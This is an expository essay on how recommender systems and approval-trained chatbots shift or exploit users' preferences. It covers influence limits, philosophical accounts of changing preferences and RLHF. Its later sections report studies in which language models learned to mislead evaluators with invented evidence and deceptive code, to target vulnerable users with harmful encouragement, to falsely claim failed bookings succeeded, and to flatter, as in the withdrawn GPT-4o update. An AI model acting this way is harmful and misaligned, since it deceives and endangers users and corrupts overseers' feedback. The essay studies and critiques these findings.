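A penalty still allows a recommender to cause a large shift if the gain in engagement is large enough, but a cap on the size of the shift would prevent this. In their 2026 proposal for "constructive alignment", Kanwal and Tran suggest a limit on influence as one of several constraints on AI systems that shape what people want. A system could pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being only in ways that stay within the limit.

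The limit compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two at time t is Δ(t). The proposal sets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

B limits total influence over the whole period, and the second condition is meant to limit the speed of change. Designers can choose a baseline that suits the setting, which might be minimal intervention for a feed or a human tutor for an educational system, since a good tutor also changes what students care about. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' distance, Δ measures the preferences directly, so it would detect a reversal of tastes even on an evenly mixed feed.

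As written, though, the second condition doesn't limit speed, because Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline at that moment, not the change since the previous step. Suppose δ is 0.10. A feed that raises a user's taste for clips by 0.01 a week relative to the baseline breaks the limit in week 11. A feed that raises the same taste by 0.09 in the first week and then stops never breaks the limit, although its shift was nine times as fast. To limit speed, the condition would have to compare Δ(t) with Δ(t − 1).

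The budget also differs from a cap on the size of a shift because it counts every week a user spends away from the baseline. With B at 2, the second feed uses 0.09 of the budget each week and exceeds it in week 23, even though nothing has changed since week one. Given enough time, any lasting influence exceeds a fixed budget, including a love of jazz that the user is glad to have. Designers could let the budget grow with time, but the proposal does not settle this, nor does it specify the values of B and δ, the measure of distance or how to estimate any of these.

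Averages could also hide large shifts in preferences. If designers calculate expected preferences over all users, a feed that pushes half of them to the left and half equally far to the right will leave the average unchanged, and Δ will be zero. To detect these shifts, designers would need to apply the limit to each user separately.

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch, with no experiments. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong. If someone is already heading into addiction, staying close to that path isn't safe, and a strict cap on departures from it would stop a system from helping. The penalty has the same problem because it also discourages those departures.

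### Users who limit their own drift

Penalties and caps both depend on the company to apply them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study what users could do by themselves. Their simulated users have opinions between −1 and 1. After a click, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' opinions and the recommended item. Without a click, it is a weighted average of only the first two. "Passive" users click with a fixed probability. "Reactive" users cut their probability of clicking, for instance by half, each time their opinion has moved further from the original than they will tolerate.

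Suppose the original opinion is 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.3 for the original opinion, 0.2 for friends and 0.5 for the recommendation. If everyone starts at 0 and always clicks, opinions settle at 0.625. Now suppose one user becomes reactive, with a tolerance of 0.4. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this user's chance of clicking will almost certainly fall to zero eventually. If the user has no friends on the platform and the friends' weight goes entirely to the user's own previous opinion, they return to 0. If all of their social influence comes from friends who keep clicking, they settle at 0.25, because the recommendations still influence them through those friends.

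The reactive user also gives up the enjoyment the content brought. With a reward of 1 per click and no friends involved, reacting is better in the long run only for users who put less than about 38% of the weight on enjoying content and the rest on keeping their original opinion. The researchers show that reacting can also be better over a limited period, before users have stopped clicking completely, if those users care enough about their original opinion.

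Part of this outcome comes from the clicking rule, which lets the probability of a click fall but never rise again. A real user might take a break and come back. The model also assumes that people know their original opinion and notice how far they've moved from it. That may be realistic for someone who finds they've become angrier about politics, but it is less so for a gradual change in taste that feels like their own. Some evidence suggests that people do manage their feeds, for example by adjusting their clicks to influence later recommendations.

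If many users behaved like this, large shifts would reduce a platform's engagement, which would weaken its incentive to cause them but not eliminate it. In the example without friends, a platform that recommended content at 0.6 instead of 1 would move a user who always clicks to about 0.38, just inside the tolerance of 0.4, and would keep every click.

The method for estimating shifts would also produce errors for reactive users. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but has started skipping it because they dislike its effect on them produces the same log as someone who has lost interest. In both cases, the assumed choice model infers that the user values gossip less. The forecast would then include a change in taste that hasn't happened, and the company would have no record that the user was trying to prevent one.

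## Whose judgment counts once preferences have changed

Penalties and caps discourage movement away from a baseline, which makes sense only if a person's earlier preferences have some authority over what happens to them later. The viewer who had no interest in celebrity feuds in January looks forward to each installment by April, and she sincerely rates the service an 8. Should her January preferences count against that rating?

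### The case for and against the later viewer

The April viewer is the one watching the videos, and she does enjoy them. Adults enjoy many things they once disliked, such as coffee and opera, and often tried them at someone else's urging. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health agencies shape preferences on purpose, for instance by teaching children to value fairness or discouraging smoking. Few children ask for their first reading lesson, but people don't generally think their later enjoyment of books is fake.

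On the other side, the January viewer might have objected to the change, and it benefited the company that caused it. That benefit alone is weak evidence against the change, since a piano teacher also earns more when a pupil comes to love the piano. But a good teacher chooses pieces partly for what the pupil will get out of them, and a recommender trained only on engagement doesn't take the viewer's benefit into account.

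Her satisfaction is real, but it may be poor evidence that the change was good for her. Philosophers were working on this problem long before recommender systems existed.

### Elster's fox

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this adaptive preference formation. If we judge outcomes by whether they satisfy desires, the fox loses nothing by being kept from grapes he no longer wants. Elster objects that we can't use this standard to choose between actions when desires adapt without limit, because whatever we do will then satisfy them.

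Suppose people's preferences always came to match the mix of clips and documentaries in their feed. A feed with 90% clips would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to its viewers, and so would a feed with 90% documentaries. An even feed would be worth only 0.50. Satisfaction surveys would therefore give the company a reason to make feeds one-sided, but no reason to prefer documentaries to clips or the reverse.

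Real preferences don't adapt that completely. Elster's concept is also narrower than induced preference shift. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster means an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A viewer who simply grew fond of clips is a different case, because she can still search for documentaries. But how the change happens matters in both cases. Elster contrasts the fox, who didn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, with a Buddhist who sets out to want less, though both end up content without them.

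### Parfit's poet, addict and reader

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether we have reason to satisfy desires we no longer have. From the age of 7 to 24, what he most wanted was to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. Most people, he suggests, would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. (Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has some doubts about Parfit's case for dismissing such desires.)

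Parfit treats value-based desires differently. If someone gives up an ideal because they now think it mistaken, they can usually ignore the old desire, unless they regard the change as a corruption. But a young radical who expects to become a conservative needn't give those future values equal weight today, because he now thinks they are worthless. In both cases, people should act on the values they hold at the time.

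This suggests that a drift from documentaries to clips is less serious than a change in someone's moral or political values. But it doesn't settle which values a company should serve. The early Bob and the conspiracy theorist he might become can each dismiss the other. Parfit is also discussing what a person has reason to do, while the company is choosing for someone else.

Another of Parfit's examples is closer to a feed. Someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a very strong desire for another dose every morning. You have plenty of the drug, so you satisfy the desire each day. If we judge your life by adding up your satisfied desires, it has improved. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a whole part of it. Your global preference is not to be an addict, and you would still hold it after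 years of injections.

Adding up someone's satisfaction with each of 1,100 clips a month has the same weakness. A user-level survey comes closer to measuring a global preference, particularly if it includes a question about how much time people want to spend on the service. But the survey may not help if the person's global preferences have changed too.

Parfit also shows why a lack of regret isn't enough to make a choice the better one. Suppose you can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and you wouldn't regret either choice. If a lack of regret were enough, each evening would be better than the other. The same problem arises for people who had been on feed A or feed B for months, since each group preferred its own feed. Parfit would also count the preferences you would have had after the other choice, and compare their strength with that of your actual preferences. If you'd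 be mildly glad to have gone to the party but extremely glad to have read *King Lear*, reading would be better.

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) applies a similar test to decisions made for other people. It discusses an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood, because it gave him a comical walk. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but that didn't justify breaking his legs. Howard argues that we have to consider how the person would feel in all the relevant futures, including the ones in which we leave him alone. If the father had left his son alone, the son would presumably have been very glad to have unbroken legs.

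### When the earlier person can't judge either

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives a reason to doubt that it's safer to trust people's judgment from before the system influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and changes what they care about. Paul's main example is having a child. People without children can't fully know what it will be like, and if they have one, they will judge the result by the preferences of a parent.

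Some philosophers reply that people can learn enough from others' reports to choose sensibly. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, you can reasonably look inside without knowing what they saw. These reports are a weaker guide if the box also changes what people enjoy, because people may then be judging it by preferences it gave them.

Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. Paul objects that this treats our future selves like other people, and that it assumes we can compare how strongly different selves care. Parfit's comparison between the party and *King Lear* depends on the same assumption. A company comparing satisfaction ratings over time would have to make it too, because an 8 in January and an 8 in April may not stand for equal amounts of satisfaction.

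Few videos are transformative in Paul's sense, but a long series of them might be. The encyclopedia makes this point about love. Coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does the dinner that follows, but after decades together two people may be very different from who they were. There may never be a single moment when someone could sensibly ask them to agree to the whole change.

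### Eight possible judges

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. They begin with the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The objectives in the table differ in whose evaluation should decide what the system does.

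| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Objections along the way don't count if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can entrench old preferences or make the later person miserable |
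| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that path and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | It still rewards clickbait and prevents useful planning |
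| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One version's objection can block any action |

The last name is short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". A system may act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose a policy that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another.

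Suppose someone mildly dislikes opera, rating each performance −1, but would come to rate each one at 100 after seeing the first. Ten performances are worth −10 by the original preferences, so ParetoUD rules them out, even though they are worth 1,000 by the later preferences.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show that judging a recommender by users' initial preferences can cause lock-in, in which the system keeps someone's preferences as they were when it learned them. This can happen even though the system seems to have no reason to change people, since changing them doesn't change the standard. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Asking him for his preferences again every month might not help,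 because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

The objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every step at −10. By the standard of his initial ambition, the assistant should make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever.

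The natural shifts objective gives the same answer, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and done nothing about it. Under the final reward objective, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he is ambitious again when he looks back. Optimizing real-time reward leaves Derek alone, although it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Optimizing initial reward protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but it does not protect Derek.

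### Does the conclusion follow?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

The examples support the first half of the claim fairly well. One clear failure shows that an objective isn't safe in every setting, though not how often it would fail in real settings. The researchers also decided for themselves which outcomes were undesirable, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree.

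The second half has less support from the examples. In five of them, the researchers never judged the result of the constrained objective or ParetoUD undesirable. The constrained objective did nothing, or kept to the default, in all five, and ParetoUD did so in four. None of the five is a clear case where doing nothing would be a serious mistake, so they can't show how much is lost through excessive caution. The argument for that loss comes from uses such as teaching and therapy, where changing people is often the system's purpose.

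A stronger argument comes from comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. The researchers gave Diana's case the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of showing Bob conspiracies, but no formula that uses only the structure and the rewards can give different answers for the two.

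If we accept both judgments, that rules out one kind of solution but still allows a standard that uses other facts. Perhaps Diana signed up for the trainer, knew that it would nudge her and can switch it off, while none of this is true of Bob. If the trainer had come with her phone and she couldn't silence it, its nudges would seem less acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone whose preferences change. That is a good reason not to wait for a perfect objective. But someone who drags a friend to the opera isn't usually trying to maximize a score, and can see when the friend is miserable. A recommender trained to maximize a score may favor recommendations that the score rates too highly, and repeat the mistake with millions of people. People's success at helping each other therefore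 supports limiting what a system may do more than it supports training the system on a roughly correct objective.

### Judging how the change happened

Some researchers would judge how someone's preferences changed as well as what they changed to. Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be, among other things, "reflectively endorsed" and "bounded against manipulation". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The case for following a change is stronger if the person considered all the information than if they overlooked some of it, so designers have to find out why people's preferences changed.

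A company could ask whether the user knew about the change, agreed to it, could reverse it and endorses it on reflection, but none of these is enough alone. Parfit's addict, for example, knows exactly what the drug does. Consent is difficult when nobody can predict the result, though someone can agree to a direction, such as hearing more classical music. Reversibility doesn't settle the matter either, because having a child is irreversible but often a good decision, and Bob could go back to his old views but doesn't want to. Endorsement has the same limit, since the clown endorsed what his father did.

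The standards are more useful together. A playlist that leads a listener to jazz easily meets them if the listener asked for something new and can turn the playlist off. A feed that gradually gives a viewer a taste for celebrity feuds would fail on knowledge and consent, even if she now endorses that taste. The company therefore can't rely on her approval alone to justify the change, though this doesn't prove that the change harmed her.

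Howard's test could make reflective endorsement harder to fake. A company could randomly assign some people to the feed, describe how the feed changed people's preferences to them and to people who never had it, and ask each group how they would feel about having been in the other. The change looks good if the jazz listeners are delighted and the others wish they had heard the playlist. It looks bad if viewers of celebrity feuds are mildly pleased and the others are very glad to have missed them. The result would still depend on comparing how strongly different people feel.

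### Instructions to the feed

New user controls put some of these standards into practice. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes controls Meta announced for Facebook on October 13. People can state their interests in their own words, and recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram has topic controls for its main feed, Reels and Explore, and TikTok has topic controls and keyword filters.

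These controls let people express a preference about the feed itself, which a click doesn't do. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks watching videos about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing videos about the illness. With the new controls, the person can ask it to stop.

The difficulty comes when later behavior conflicts with the instruction. Meta combines what people write with its existing signals, and TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives the request "no more celebrity feuds" the same weight as skipping 20 clips, and that each clip watched offsets one skip. If the viewer still watches three such clips a day, her behavior will outweigh her request within a week.

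Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. After a softer request to "show less," the system could still adapt to the user's behavior. That seems right, because watching a clip to the end is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it may show only that the clip appealed to the viewer's impulsive side, and that appeal may be why the viewer asked the system to remove such clips.

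A viewer's later instruction should count for more than her later behavior. If she writes "show me celebrity feuds again", the system should normally comply, since a permanent ban would lock in her old preferences. Alice's case is harder because she asked the assistant in advance to refuse her. One compromise would be to let her cancel that request, with the change taking effect a day later. This would respect a lasting change of mind without giving in to every craving. The company could also ask people from time to time whether they still want a topic removed, but asking every evening would wear them down.

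European law doesn't settle the conflict. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any ways users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. According to Trattner, neither rule creates a general requirement to offer a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

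Controls do little for people who never open the settings, and Trattner notes that they can't replace safe defaults. They also can't show whether the feed shaped a request. Someone who acquired a taste for celebrity feuds from the feed may sincerely type "more celebrity feuds", and following the request would strengthen that taste. But written requests could help a company look for such shifts if it randomly assigned people to ranked or chronological feeds and compared what they later asked for.

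## Language models trained on human approval

A chatbot runs on a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Human approval plays no part in this first stage of training, but it matters a great deal later, when companies train the model partly on how people judge its answers. If people come to rate a chatbot more highly, it may be serving them better, or it may have changed or misled them.

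### From ratings to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps:

1. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.
2. People judge the model's answers. They often see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, but they may also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
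3. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments.
4. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Companies use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people could supply. It does the same job as the models that predict survey answers on a feed. For comparisons between two answers, the standard formula is

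probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is again the logistic function. If people choose A over B about 73% of the time, the reward model should score A one point higher.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) credits training on human approval with remarkable improvements in helpfulness, but objects that a single reward model averages the preferences of people who want different things. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the language model learns to be direct with everyone.

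*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want (such as a correct answer), how people rate the answer, and the rating the reward model predicts. If the reward model gives a high score to an answer that people dislike, they can notice the mistake when they read the answer. But if people approve of a wrong answer, collecting more ratings from them won't reveal the problem.

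### Three ways to earn approval

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to check a business plan that contains an arithmetic error. The chatbot can get a good rating by finding the error. It can also get one by saying the sums are correct, because the person still wants correct sums but wrongly believes they have them. The person's preferences would shift only in a third case, where months of encouragement lead them to want a supportive companion more than a careful checker, and they rate cheerful answers highly even when they know nobody has checked the sums.

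| Route to approval | What the rater wants | If the rater learned all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Real help | Unchanged | They would still approve |
| Misleading the rater | Unchanged | They would stop approving |
| Preference shift | Changed | They might still approve, although their earlier self would not have |

Changing someone's moral or political views can count as a preference shift, because those views affect what the person wants from an answer. Giving someone a false belief about the answer itself counts as misleading them.

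Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Praise for a weak essay misleads a writer who wants to know how good it is. But people liked praise before chatbots existed, so a model that flatters them may be satisfying an existing taste. Sycophancy causes a preference shift only if the person comes to want more praise than before or loses interest in criticism.

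Language models are most like recommenders when companies train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because the person who receives the answer then also supplies the reward, as on a feed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can then use information about a user to get a better rating from that person. If a company uses only paid annotators, changing an ordinary user's wants doesn't increase the model's reward, since that user never rates an answer. The model also usually has no information about the annotator.

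If training scores each conversation separately, it doesn't reward a chatbot for changing a user's tastes in ways that may bring more approval later. A chatbot trained this way resembles a myopic recommender. However, a company could still reward that later approval by keeping whichever version people return to most over several months.

### Wrong answers that convince people

The best evidence on whether language models learn to mislead people comes from an early experiment with small models. In 2024, Wen and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF to two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

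The researchers then asked people to judge answers and programs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

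| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three tests. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the specific reward, readers judging the trained model did worse than chance.

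After the model was trained with RLHF, readers were also more often completely confident in wrong answers. The programming students accepted more faulty programs, but typically with 75% confidence rather than 100%.

The trained models had become better at making mistakes look right. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves within an argument. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

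There is little reason to think that the evaluators' wants had changed. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments throughout, and nobody saw the same question twice. The rise in approval is therefore easier to explain by misleading answers than by a shift in preferences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of appearing correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

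The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. The size of the effect could be quite different for a current model and a user with more time. But many of the ratings that companies collect also come from people who spend only a minute or so on each answer.

### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

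Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Other language models played the users. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and covered four kinds of task.

| Task | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful that the user already wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
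| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had gone through, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying a cigarette | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with any opinion, however extreme |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and political tasks, the model catered to wants and opinions users already had. In the booking task, it misled people who still wanted a ticket. Only the advice on risky first steps looks much like a preference shift. Those users began undecided, and the model earned better ratings later in the conversation by getting them to act. Williams and colleagues describe that setup as unrealistic.

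In the first round of experiments, every simulated user gave feedback of this kind. The researchers then changed the therapy task so that most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their backgrounds. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions left out that clue.

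Training on user approval can teach a model to treat even a small group of users differently. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets all 100. The gain over sound advice is small, but it comes entirely from conversations that look different from the rest, so the model can learn to respond differently in them without losing approval elsewhere.

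A company could easily miss this targeting, because a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with the vulnerable users. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. The countermeasures they tried had mixed results.

As with the simulated recommenders, these results show that training can find a weakness in user feedback if one exists. They don't show how many real people have that weakness, how strongly their ratings reflect it, or how often it would come up in ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward, so the harmful advice in the therapy task partly reflects that choice. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback, which seems plausible. They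 didn't test this on real people, partly because the test could have harmed participants.

The simulated users also couldn't develop lasting preferences, because each conversation began with a new scripted person. That person had no friends who might object and no time afterward to regret anything. The researchers tried longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that a language model will learn to change people over a long period to please them later.

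### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

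OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

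This can happen even if every signal still accurately reflects what it measures. Training may start to favor a flattering answer over a frank one when thumbs-up ratings are given more weight, just as a feed may rank a different clip first when replies are.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

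The episode shows that a company can have favorable user data for a model that it soon judges to be worse. It is weaker evidence about what made the model worse, because OpenAI published no figures, changed several things at once and didn't report a test with the thumbs-up signal removed. It also isn't good evidence that the model changed what users wanted, because test users seem to have liked it without months of use. They probably already enjoyed agreement, or didn't notice what was wrong with the advice.

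In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery or discover that the advice was bad, but much less if they come to depend on the flattery, because training for long-term satisfaction can also reward influence that people learn to like.

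### Advice about quarrels

Experiments on people can show whether sycophantic advice changes them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models sided with users. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

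Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers had set the model either to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do or to disapprove of them.

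| Outcome in the live conversations | Supportive model compared with disapproving model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again for similar questions | +13% |

The effects on people's judgment were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who got critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got supportive ones. Telling participants that a human had written the reply made them rate it more highly but didn't change how much it swayed their view of the quarrel.

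Here approval rose together with a change in what people believed and intended to do. This resembles a preference shift, but the results don't show that the change caused the higher ratings. People may have liked the supportive answers simply because they were pleasant, and would have liked them even if their view of the quarrel hadn't changed. Researchers could test this by later showing both groups the same frank advice about the same quarrel. If the supportive model had changed what people wanted from advice, its users should rate the frank advice lower than the other group does.

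The experiments also had no neutral comparison, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral answers as support. They compared supportive answers with disapproving ones instead, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite than they would have been without it. They also measured intentions right after the conversation, before people had a chance to apologize or reconsider.

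### How much agreement people like

Two later experiments suggest that people prefer flattery only up to a point. If they always preferred more, training on approval would keep pushing models to flatter more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, one was gently sycophantic and one was extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written.

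People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, so approval differed without a detectable difference in how often opinions changed. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

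In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Some decided alone, some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some first talked to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbots gave 63% more arguments for the side a person was leaning toward than against it. People rated the more sycophantic chatbots slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance.

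These results don't necessarily conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic answers, because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval. Naveed and Fain found that approval rose from a frank version of the model to the ordinary one, then leveled off. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary model more sycophantic lowered approval a little. All three results are consistent with approval rising as a model becomes more agreeable, up to roughly the level of current models, and then leveling off or falling.

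If that is right, training on approval would make models fairly sycophantic but no more than that, unless they could identify users who like more sycophancy than average. The amount users like most could also shift if their tastes change with use, which short experiments can't detect.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people long enough to look for changes in what they wanted. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

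The researchers changed how strongly a model behaved like a friend by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote. They used this method because users can't easily override it by asking the model to act differently. At one extreme, the model joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself as if it had a life, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and each person talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

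After their first conversation, people rated the friendly settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the friendly models had slowly fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. People with friendly models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and the gap widened with time. At the end of the month, they were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, after adjustment for their initial interest. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

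The increased interest in AI companionship is the most direct evidence here that a language model can change what people want. The groups were alike at the start, and the difference appeared only after repeated use. But this was a fairly small change in what people said they intended to do, and Kirk and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether they did it.

The researchers also sorted people by how their own ratings had moved over the month.

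| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

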